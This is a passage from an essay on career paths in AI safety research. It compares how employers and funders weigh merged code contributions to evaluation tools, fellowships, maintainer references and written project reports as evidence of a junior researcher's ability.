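Programmes for new researchers therefore run their own tests. Two of the fellowships that McKenna applied for had timed coding assessments, and one of those two, along with several others, asked for essays about papers. Getting a port merged would prepare a contributor fairly well for the coding, but not for the time limit, and would help with the essays only if they had thought critically about the benchmark.

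Employers seem to treat tooling work mainly as evidence of engineering ability. ResumeGeni's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)*, a job site's copy of an Apollo Research advertisement, lists experience with Inspect as a bonus. Its main requirements include spotting unexpected behaviour in large, messy datasets and explaining findings clearly. Apollo advertised a separate software engineering job building and maintaining evaluation libraries, according to ResumeGeni's *Full-stack Software Engineer (Research team)* (2026). Two advertisements from one organisation are weak evidence, but Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, made the same distinction as a funder. Hobbhahn funded Duong to do more work on tools, giving Duong's work on SAELens and two other tools as the reason.

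MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They also wanted people who could find their way around large codebases, which MATS Research suggests practising through pull requests. But the most essential skill, and the hardest to find, was research taste, including the ability to choose and scope projects without constant guidance.

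A single merged pull request shows little beyond familiarity with the codebase. A contributor whose work a maintainer has reviewed for six months has better evidence, because the maintainer can describe how the contributor responds to criticism and whether they catch their own mistakes. This helps most if the maintainer also does research or is known to people who do.

Even then, the maintainer has mostly seen the person work to a specification. Some employers told MATS Research that three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Employers would learn even less about independence from a port. MATS runs fellowships, so it has an interest in employers valuing them, but this finding isn't favourable to its own programme.

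The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They already found senior engineers much better at using agents, because senior engineers notice badly designed code that junior ones often accept. If that continues, the ability to debug and criticise code will matter more to employers, and a list of merged code will be weaker evidence of that ability.

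A written account gives an employer more to assess. BlueDot tells engineers to spend at least a full day writing up a week-long project, and reports that several hiring managers have made offers or sped up applications because of excellent projects. BlueDot promotes such projects, and it doesn't say how many of the excellent ones were contributions to tools. Participants in its *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, some of whom have fixed TransformerLens issues, spend 25 hours on a project and publish a post about it. Someone who ported Stockroom could explain why it first scored 72%, which causes they ruled out and in what order, and how well a solver does by always picking the longest answer. A research team could judge that reasoning even if another person or an AI wrote the code.
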